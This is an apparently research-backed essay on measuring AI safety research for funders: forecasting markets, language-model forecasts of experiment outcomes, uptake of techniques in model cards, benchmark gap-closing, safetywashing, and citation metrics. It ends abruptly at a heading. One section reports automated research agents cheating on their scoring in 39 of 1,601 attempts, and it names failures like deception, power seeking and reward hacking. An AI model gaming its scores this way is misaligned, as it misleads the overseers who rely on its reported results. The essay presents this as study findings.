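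The long-range forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The latest estimate on Metaculus' ten-year question, covering February 2021 to February 2031, is 14,500 papers. Subtracting the 2021–2026 estimate leaves about 1,800 papers a year from 2027, fewer than steady growth would produce in 2026 alone. Subtracting medians gives only a rough figure, particularly when forecasts have a long upper tail, and some of the forecasters differed between the two questions. But both estimates can be close to correct only if growth was very uneven or if the field shrinks. A funder can check for such inconsistencies, as Sempere did with researchers' valuations, years before either question resolves.

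None of these numbers measures the size of the safety field. Using a classifier, the Emerging Technology Observatory found an average of about 7,500 safety articles a year from 2018 to 2023, more than ten times the yearly count on Metaculus. The Observatory searches far more than the single repository used for the Metaculus count, and the two counts use different methods to identify safety papers. Forecasters answering a question like the one on Metaculus are partly predicting how often researchers will use certain words, and even an accurate forecast would give a funder little information about the quality of the papers.

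### Which work will matter?

In Manifold's *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was* most significant, AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau asked people to predict which work from those years he would later judge to have contributed most to progress in AI alignment and safety. People bet play money on Manifold, and the price of an option works as a probability. Papers and forum posts were both eligible, so the market could include work that citation databases miss.

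In December 2024, shortly before the market was due to close, traders had several years of hindsight but still put no option above 18%. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, was at 15%, and "Discovering Agents", a paper on how to recognise a system that pursues goals, was at 14%. "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method for training a model with feedback from another model that follows written principles, was at 6%, as was a theoretical paper on how training could produce a model with goals of its own.

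Pfau acknowledged that his criterion was very subjective. A trader who bet on the work he chose would therefore have shown skill at predicting Pfau, who might disagree with most other researchers. A related Manifold market suggests that even predicting Pfau is hard. In *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should be the focus*, he asked whether he would believe that the alignment community should focus on aligning AI systems that do AI research. The market stood at 52% on 9 January 2025 and resolved to no on 21 January.

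The idea would be more useful with a better judge. A funder could announce that in 2029 a panel of 20 researchers will use written criteria to rate 30 pieces of work from 2026, and ask forecasters now to predict the ratings. The panel would have three more years of evidence than any grantmaker has today, and a well-run market would give the funder an early estimate of its ratings. Those ratings would still be opinions and could be wrong, but forecasters couldn't do well just by knowing one person's tastes.

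### Which research will AI speed up first?

Grants made now will pay for research done partly by AI systems. If those systems soon make one kind of research much cheaper, a funder might pay people to do other kinds, or pay for tools that help safety research benefit too. One forecaster spent about a week predicting which areas of AI research would be the first to progress ten times as fast as today because of automation. He scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how quickly researchers can tell whether an idea worked, how much computing they need and how far the work depends on new insights. He then combined the scores using his own weights.

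He expects most areas of capabilities research to reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. The table gives his expectations for six areas.

| Area | Type | Expected order | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | Capabilities | Among the first | Progress is easy to verify and commercially valuable |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | Among the first | Same reasons |
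| Algorithms for pre-training, the first stage of building a model | Capabilities | Later than other capabilities areas | Experiments need a lot of computing |
| Control | Safety | Among the first in safety | Much of the work is engineering, and companies have some interest in it |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | Among the first in safety | Same reasons |
| Alignment theory | Safety | Last | Progress is hard to verify and depends on insight |

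The largest gap between safety and capabilities research was in the quality of feedback, a problem the essay on alignment auditing also describes. The forecaster suggests a similar remedy, building benchmarks and model organisms (models with deliberate flaws) so that safety researchers and the AI systems that help them can tell sooner what works.

A commenter objected that capabilities research also depends on insight, citing the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The forecaster accepted that his ranking would matter less if the next big advance came from a different kind of system. He also warned that the results depend on weights he was unsure of, and that AI could speed up every area at almost the same time.

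Nobody has scored this forecast, and it can't be scored as written. It gives an order but no dates, and "ten times the progress" has no clear meaning because the field has no agreed unit of progress. A narrower forecast could be scored if a research organisation timed people each year on a fixed set of tasks from every area, with and without AI help. The tasks might include building a test for cyber capabilities or finding an error in a proof. The forecast would name the area where AI help would first cut the time by 90%.

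### Which idea will work?

Language models are trained on far more papers than any grantmaker has read, so they might be good at predicting the results of experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. Each example gives a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two ideas for reaching it. The forecaster predicts which idea did better across the benchmarks. One kind of example compares two methods for jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to break its own rules.

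The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a program that searches for relevant papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. They also recruited 25 experts for the natural language processing part of the test.

| Forecaster | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 pairs | 77% |
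| Untuned models such as o3, with the same paper search | All 1,585 pairs | No better than guessing |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | Natural language processing | 64.4% |
| Human experts | Natural language processing | 48.9% |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | Unpublished ideas, some written by an AI system | 63.6% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the experts' result is a reason for caution about choosing projects by asking specialists. Experts might still be able to spot hopeless ideas, but the test may not have measured this, because every pair consisted of ideas that somebody had thought worth testing, and the hopeless ones may never have reached a paper.

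Accuracy on unpublished ideas matters most for funding, since funders choose among projects that nobody has carried out. One possible reason for the drop from 77% is that researchers describe an idea differently once they know it has worked, which could give the model clues. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reports extensive tests for superficial clues, such as an idea's complexity, and finds that the system did not exploit them, but tests cannot cover every possible clue. Another possible reason is that the unpublished ideas were less like the training examples.

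An accuracy of 63.6% would still be useful. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can test only one from each pair. It would test the better idea about 50 times by tossing a coin and about 64 times by following the model, for very little extra money. However, the better of two ideas may still be poor. The method also works only when both ideas aim at the same benchmarks, so it could help a laboratory choose between two ways of detecting jailbreaks, but not a funder choosing between jailbreak detection and research on regulation.

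The evidence that untuned models fail is also dated for this field, since o3 is from 2025. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) repeated the test with ideas and results from public leaderboards, and found that small models trained for the task matched or beat the leading general models. A research group could therefore run a good forecaster cheaply. However, the study covers only natural language processing, and it does not show that researchers who use such a model to shortlist ideas end up with better projects.

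Neither study's main results separate safety from other topics. Jailbreaking is a promising topic on which to start testing forecasts of safety results, because attacks and defences have success rates that researchers can compare. But a funder with perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would still face the weaknesses of safety benchmarks described earlier.

### Topics, citations and the next paper

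*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses broader questions about where research is going. Its benchmark is built from 98,000 AI papers posted on arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. Forecasting systems can learn from the first year and make predictions about the second. The seven tasks include predicting who will work together, which earlier papers a team will build on, and how each topic's share of papers will change.

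The topic forecasts are the closest to the growth forecasts described earlier, but they cover 202 fixed topics instead of citation clusters. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods. One extended each topic's past trend in a straight line, and others assumed that topics with highly cited papers or well-known authors would grow.

| Method | Correlation with the actual change in share | R² |
|---|---|---|
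| Citations to the topic's recent papers | 0.61 | −2.37 |
| Straight-line trend | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Reputation of the topic's authors (h-index) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

R² is the fraction of the variation between topics that a forecast explains. It is negative when the forecast does worse than giving every topic the true average change. Citations were therefore the best guide to which topics would gain or lose ground, but very poor at predicting by how much. Even the best forecast had an R² of only 0.17, so it left most of the variation unexplained. A funder could use these methods to choose which topics to examine more closely, but shouldn't base a budget on the predicted size of the changes.

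In another task, Ajith and colleagues predicted how many citations a paper would receive in its first 12 months, a measure of early attention that may not reflect usefulness. They compared predictions from a paper's title and abstract with predictions from bibliometric data, such as its authors' past citations. Neither was better in every respect.

| Information used | Average error, in citations | Rank correlation | Correlation of raw counts |
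|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 4.67 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Bibliometric data | 4.79 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Title, abstract, the papers it builds on, and its authors' earlier papers | 4.58 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| All of these together | 4.52 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| An AI agent that designed its own method | 4.31 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The text was better for ranking papers, which could help a funder notice good work by unknown researchers. Bibliometric data had the higher correlation with raw citation counts, a measure on which a few very highly cited papers have a large influence. Papers in the test year received 5.8 citations on average, and even the best method's typical error was about three quarters of that.

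The most ambitious task was to write the title and abstract of a future paper from the earlier papers it would build on. Ajith and colleagues used a language model to score each attempt's similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the earlier papers at random scored 4.31. Some attempts scored much higher than average. In one example, the real paper found a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates when the text provided doesn't answer a question. GPT-5 with search proposed nearly the same thing and scored 9.

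The task is easier than real forecasting because the model receives a list of the papers that the future work will draw on, which a funder wouldn't know in advance. To simulate a whole year of research, Ajith and colleagues also had to predict the authors and sources. In that simulation, GPT-5's papers were less varied than the real ones and became more and more like its own earlier output. A funder who relied on such a system to suggest projects might end up with a narrow portfolio.

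Ajith and colleagues report results for AI research as a whole and give no separate score for safety. They have released the data, with topic labels for every paper, so anyone could repeat the topic and citation forecasts on the safety papers alone. This would take little work and would show whether safety research is easier or harder to predict than the rest of the field.

### Choosing a research direction

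Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, tested whether language models can make research decisions, which even a good forecast of topics or citations leaves to the researcher. They wrote 500 tasks set at dates in late 2025 and gave each system only papers from before the relevant date. Depending on the task, the system had to choose which of several directions would gain momentum, identify the main obstacle in an area, rank options for a research plan, or choose a suitable venue for a project. Tian and colleagues compared the answers with reference answers based on later papers.

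Tian and colleagues tested four language models alone and as part of three research agents, which search papers and work through a problem in several steps. The next table scores the answers from 0 to 1 on how well they agreed with the later reference and how persuasive reviewers would probably find them. The persuasiveness score comes from a statistical model that the team trained on human ratings of 1,200 answers.

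| Language model | Agreement, model alone | Agreement, with agents | Persuasiveness, model alone | Persuasiveness, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.634 | 0.637–0.655 | 0.591 | 0.636–0.649 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.619 | 0.636–0.648 | 0.688 | 0.741–0.748 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.586 | 0.623–0.657 | 0.503 | 0.555–0.569 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.627 | 0.624–0.637 | 0.601 | 0.619–0.646 |

Averaged over the models and agents, using an agent raised agreement by about 0.02 and persuasiveness by about 0.05. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the larger gain in persuasiveness should worry a funder who reads reports written by such agents. One agent, planning research on AI systems that act in physical environments, ranked testing those systems last because the tools were immature. It scored 0.892 for how well its evidence supported its points, but only 0.200 for agreement, because the reference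 answer treated the same lack of good tests as the top priority.

Tian and colleagues reduced such errors by adding a check before the final answer. For example, an agent looking for the main obstacle in an area had to separate causes from symptoms before choosing an obstacle. The checks raised average agreement by 0.028, and the answers with the most serious errors improved most.

The agreement scores are hard to interpret on their own. Tian and colleagues compared five kinds of system but no human forecasters, so a score of 0.64 could be better or worse than an experienced grantmaker's. The reference answers also depend partly on judgement. Language models drafted them, human experts revised them, and every task about choosing a direction accepted several neighbouring answers as well as the main one.

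The four subject areas are language-model agents, further training of language models, systems that retrieve documents, and image generation. None of them is safety. Some tasks may involve safety, because Tian and colleagues looked for safety concerns among the obstacles in each area, but they report no separate result for safety.

*CUSP*, a benchmark that covers natural science as well as AI, is even further from safety research. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which uses scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, and found that a model's skill at scientific reasoning is not a reliable sign of its skill at forecasting. A funder therefore can't assume that the model with the best scores on science exams will be the best at judging proposals. The AI events come from lists of popular papers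 and from leaderboards for tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The natural-science events come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and must have clearly measurable outcomes. Much of alignment theory would not meet criteria like these, and a safety project that failed without attracting attention would be unlikely to appear on any list.

A funder could fill part of this gap by testing forecasts on experiments its own applicants propose. Suppose it receives proposals for 100 pairs of small safety experiments, where the two experiments in each pair have the same measurable goal, and runs them all. Before the work starts, it asks a panel of experts and a tuned language model to predict the winner of each pair. If the model were right 64 times, its true accuracy would probably be between about 55% and 73%, which is enough to distinguish it from guessing. The funder would also learn whether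 its experts predict safety results better than the 25 specialists predicted language-processing results.

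## Measuring what safety research changes

Funders are paying for safer AI systems, which papers, benchmark results and forecasts do not directly measure. Supporters of measuring effects would therefore ask whether developers use a result and whether it makes their systems safer, instead of counting papers. A method reduces no risk if nobody uses it, however many researchers cite it. Even without citations, a test may greatly reduce risk if its results lead a company to hold back a dangerous model.

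*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, part of the problem is that developers don't use what researchers have already found, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Researchers seldom study whether their findings are used, and only 0.4% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* audit a system. Safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often lacked feedback on whether anyone used their work, and participants who described their own safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks.

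### Uptake

An analyst can measure the uptake of a safety technique by recording which of developers' published documents describe its use. These include system cards or model cards, which describe a model's training, tests and safeguards, and safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous.

Nobody keeps a central record of this kind. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses citations and GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark code, but both measure attention more than use. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring use. It takes the benchmark tables from five developers' release reports, merges different names for the same test, and keeps only benchmarks cited in at least two reports. The paper selects capability tests this way, but the same rule would work for safety tests.

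A search for published safety benchmark results might not find many. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but its table of responsible-AI benchmarks is mostly empty. According to AI News, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

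An empty entry in a table of public safety benchmarks doesn't mean that a company did no safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests in each developer's documents. To judge whether a model could automate AI research, one company combined its own tasks with outside ones, and another used RE-Bench, an open-source set of research-engineering tasks. Outside research can thus be part of a company's safety assessment without appearing in the table.

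Searching these documents for keywords would be quick but misleading. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the use of safety terms depends more on who developed a model than on its popularity or technical features. Many safety sections contain only general warnings, with no test protocol. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 model cards by level of detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and over 80% had nothing on interpretability, the safety subfield with the most conference papers. The sample covers many kinds of model, though, and most of the developers may have had no reason to use interpretability.

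A useful coding rule should distinguish between mentioning a method, testing it and deploying it. For example, the following rule would do this for a method that looks for hidden goals in a model.

| Level | What the document must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | It names the technique but reports no result | The company plans to explore the method |
| Testing | It reports a result on an identified model and describes the test | Auditors ran the method on the new model and found two suspicious goals |
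| Deployment | The technique is part of the released system, its training or the rule for releasing it | The company runs the method on every model and won't release one that fails |

Two people would code each passage separately, without knowing who funded the technique, and give it the highest level that the text clearly supports. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safeguards that its members employ or research. If a passage doesn't make clear whether members employ a safeguard or research it, coders would record a mention. They would also note whether the document credits the original research. For standards and regulations, they would separate rules that recommend a technique from rules that require it, and check each company's own documents for evidence of compliance.

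Suppose eight of ten system cards mention technique A, but only two report testing it and none reports deploying it. Four cards mention technique B, all four report testing it, and three report deploying it. A ranks higher if we count mentions, but B ranks higher if we count reported deployments. Counts of promises and actions can differ too. According to METR, twenty companies had signed the safety framework commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul by December 2025, while twelve companies had published a framework.

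Researchers can also state in advance what uptake of their work would look like. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes a scorecard for model cards and describes its stages of adoption. In the second stage, other researchers would use the software, and in the third, AI companies and evaluation organisations would add the scorecard to their templates. Neither had happened when the paper appeared, so a funder could check two years later whether either had.

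The main weakness of uptake as a measure is that a company can use a technique that doesn't work well. Anthropic audited its models before release, but it acknowledged in an assessment of later cybersecurity incidents that the audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Auditing would still have reached the highest level under the coding rule.

### Improvement on a known failure

A more demanding approach is to measure a safety problem before and after someone applies a new method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which Anthropic also published, applies this approach to research carried out by AI agents. It covers ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and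 concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. The agents shared their results with each other. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

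On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on n benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

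The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the target behaviour in nearly all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

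Anthropic warns against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An idea that damaged the model's other abilities scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the human baseline. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

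The study reports both results and costs, which allows a rough productivity estimate that most safety research lacks. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, and a researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $128 excludes computing for training, the agents' initial reading, and the work of building the benchmarks and the agent system. Searching for a fix can therefore be cheap once other people have defined the failure and built good tests for it.

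Any score that researchers optimise also creates an incentive to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the methods they report came from cheating. A human team under pressure to show a funder progress might be similarly tempted.

The larger limitation is that many problems have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks people can't easily supervise, automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. A funder who paid only for measured improvement would neglect work on these problems.

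### When safety scores follow capability

Safety scores can also rise without any safety research, because a more capable model does better on many kinds of test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this was among the benchmarks of the time. The term means presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.

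Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between these scores and each safety benchmark. This measure compares rankings. For n models without ties, it is:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings would give −100%. In the following table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

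| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
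| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The top four safety benchmarks in the table were hardly distinct from capability tests, since capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem, and they recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that training larger models won't solve.

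A high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes safety, since the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The correlation also describes differences between models, while a researcher usually wants to know what a method does to one model. Chen and colleagues kept the model fixed, so their gains could not have come from switching to a bigger one. Ren and colleagues approve of such controls but warn that later researchers often drop them.

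Work on AI agents since then has found a weaker link between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between the two averaged −0.14 on a test of misalignment and 0.26 on a test of jailbreaks. This suggests that developers' choices matter a lot, though half of the 22 models in the jailbreak test refused every request, so that test couldn't rank those models against each other. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also reports that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

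A safety score that is independent of capability can still be a poor guide. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety tests with the same label did not. The reason may be that concepts such as deception have several parts, so progress on one test may not carry over to another. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that when their agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Scores also depend on the setting. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, models' safety rates on TruthfulQA fell by 1 to 38 percentage points when software split each task into parts and combined the answers.

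### Valuing a safeguard by the risk it removes

Uptake and benchmark scores don't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. For rare disasters, analysts can ask forecasters to estimate the risk with and without the safeguard, and take the difference as its value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* did this with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

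| Scenario | Median specialist's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No stated condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are a package in which companies would keep the most capable models' weights private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and governments would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate is for the influenza scenario, so it should be subtracted from that scenario's 1.25%, not from the better-known 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario. The difference is 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction would save an expected 850 lives in 2028 if the scenario comes true.

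A research project would deserve only part of this credit. Suppose the influenza scenario has a 20% chance of happening, and the project adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the whole package is in place. The project would then save an expected 8.5 lives in that year (850 × 0.2 × 0.05). Both percentages are invented, and a funder would have to estimate them. The survey can't show how to divide the credit between jailbreak protection and DNA screening, because the 0.4% estimate assumes both.

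These estimates also depend on the forecasters' judgement. Most of them expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but when the institute ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. A later group overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete three core laboratory tasks in a randomised trial. Their median predictions were 27% for those with access to language models and 12% for those with only the internet. In the trial, which had 153 participants, the results were 5.2% and 6.6%. After learning the results, the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

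The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show what newer ones make possible. It shows that a high score on a written test may not translate into laboratory skill, which weakens the 1.5% estimate in particular. The estimated link between skill and risk looks more consistent. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that half of novices completed the tasks, the median risk rose to 1.3%, close to the earlier specialists' 1.25% for a similar scenario. A funder who wants to improve these valuations could therefore start by repeating the trial with current models, with and without safeguards.

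*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against biological risk using forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants. Even with good forecasts, this method favours harms that people can describe precisely. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an epidemic that kills more than a stated number of people, but not the chance of a failure that nobody has yet imagined, though research on that failure could be just as valuable.

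### Credit and delay

It is hard to tell from any of the three measures how much of a change a piece of research caused. Even a developer with access to its own training records may not know. Anthropic, for example, found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models and had some evidence that changes in its training environments were the cause, but presented this only as a hypothesis.

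Supporters reply that experiments can sometimes divide the credit. In one run on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial review of the literature, and the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That 8.7-point drop is a rough estimate of what earlier papers contributed. It rests on a single run per condition, and it may be too low, because the agents' underlying model had probably learned about many of those papers in training. Still, a developer could test its own safety training the same way, by removing one technique at a time. If two techniques work only together, the developer should credit them jointly, since removing either would lose the whole benefit.

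The delay between research and its use is a problem for any funder who wants an answer soon. In the 2026 study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on a technique published in 2023. An evaluation one year after publication would have missed this use. Funders can avoid the wait by tracing the research behind the safeguards that companies use today, but this includes only research that succeeded. To learn how often such work succeeds, they also need to follow a full set of old grants, including the failures.

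The effects of basic research are the hardest to measure. A theory of how systems come to have goals may take decades to influence a product, and may do so through several later papers that don't mention it. Measuring effects would therefore push funders towards quick fixes for known failures. Defenders of measurement can answthat some projects do bring benefits later while others use that promise as an excuse, so a funder should ask for earlier signs of usefulness. A theorist could name a problem that the theory should help another team solve within three years, such as predicting which training changes will make a model pursue an unintended goal. If the team does no better with the theory than without it, the funder has some evidence that the theory isn't useful, long before any company could have used the work.

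## Do citations show which safety research was useful?

Citations are often the earliest public sign that other researchers have found a paper useful. A funder can look them up a year or two after publication, for theory as easily as for engineering, and usually long before any company adopts the work. Supporters of bibliometrics therefore use citations to identify important papers. People who prefer to measure a paper's effects object that researchers cite papers for many reasons, and that developers may rely on a paper without citing it.

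### What a citation records

An author may cite a paper to criticise it, to credit it for a method they used, or just to support a sentence in the introduction. Each of these adds one to the paper's citation count, so a proposed defence against jailbreaks could collect hundreds of citations from researchers who broke it.

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and papers in fast-growing areas have more new authors to cite them. Suppose every new paper in an area cites ten older papers from the same area. If the area has 100 older papers and 100 new ones, the older papers gain an average of 10 citations each. If it has 1,000 of each, the average is still 10. But if 300 new papers join 100 older ones, the average rises to 30. Growth therefore raises the average, even if the area is growing only because its topic is fashionable. An area's size matters more for its most popular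 papers, because a paper in an area with 100 new papers a year can gain at most 100 citations a year from within the area.

Some kinds of paper attract citations because they are convenient to cite. Authors can cite one survey instead of 20 papers, and anyone who runs a benchmark normally cites the paper that introduced it. Citations to a benchmark reflect real use, but a widely used safety benchmark can be a poor measure of safety, as Ren and colleagues found. Researchers also cite their own earlier work, often for good reasons, so a team that publishes a lot can raise its own citation counts.

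### Normalised scores

Bibliometricians correct for some of these differences by comparing each paper with similar ones. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) describe the standard method, which sets a paper's citations against the average for a reference set, usually papers from the same field and year:

normalised citation score = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of papers in the same field and year

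A paper with 40 citations in a field where the average is 80 scores 0.5, while one with 12 citations in a field where the average is 6 scores 2. The second paper has fewer citations but scores higher because it has twice the average for its field.

The score depends on which field an analyst assigns the paper to, and much safety research could go under either safety or general machine learning. In this invented example, papers in general machine learning average 30 citations and safety papers average 12.

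| Paper | Citations | Score as a safety paper | Score as a machine-learning paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against adversarial inputs | 24 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Theory of how models acquire goals | 15 | 1.25 | Not a plausible choice |

With the same citations, the defence paper scores 2.0 if the analyst classes it as safety research but 0.8 if the analyst classes it as machine learning. The other paper scores 1.25 as safety research, so the choice of field for the defence paper determines which of the two ranks higher. Such cases are common, since *Whose Safety?* left most of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers out of its own safety class.

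If an analyst normalises citations to interpretability papers against interpretability and citations to control papers against control, both areas average exactly 1, because each is being compared with itself. A funder can then use the scores to identify the leading papers within each area, but not to tell which area did better. Comparing areas requires a broader reference field, such as all of AI, which brings back the differences in growth and citing habits that normalisation was supposed to remove.

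### Why safety papers average more citations

ETO found that AI safety articles published from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. If scores were calculated by dividing an article's citations by the average for all AI articles, the average safety article would score 1.75. Much of the difference could come from ETO's broad definition of safety research, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that other researchers value safety work.

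The notable safety clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* cover themes such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial examples, the subject of the largest cluster that Toner and Acharya found, also fall under the definition. A few popular subjects like these could account for safety's whole lead in citations. If they made up 30% of safety articles and averaged 60 citations, the other 70% would have to average about 14, less than AI as a whole, to give an overall average of 28.

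The definition also favours types of article that tend to attract citations. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, review papers can count as safety research, while articles that stress benchmark gains as evidence of their value are less likely to. Many routine machine-learning papers report a small benchmark gain and attract little notice. Leaving them out of the safety group but keeping them in the AI total would widen the gap. The AI total also includes a lot of applied work, where citation habits differ. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine alone at roughly 10% of all English-language AI articles.

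The average is also a poor guide to a typical paper's citations. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations. Of these 11,829 articles, 1,643 were among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, and those averaged 235.3 citations. This 14% therefore received about 68% of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18. A funder who expected a typical project to match the overall average would probably be disappointed.

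Average citation counts also depend on the age of the papers. In the earlier edition, which covered 2017 to 2022, safety articles averaged 33 citations and AI articles overall averaged 16, the same as in the later edition. One likely reason the safety average later fell to 28 is that many safety articles were published in 2023 and had had little time to collect citations. The drop doesn't show that safety research became less useful.

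### Citations against peer judgement

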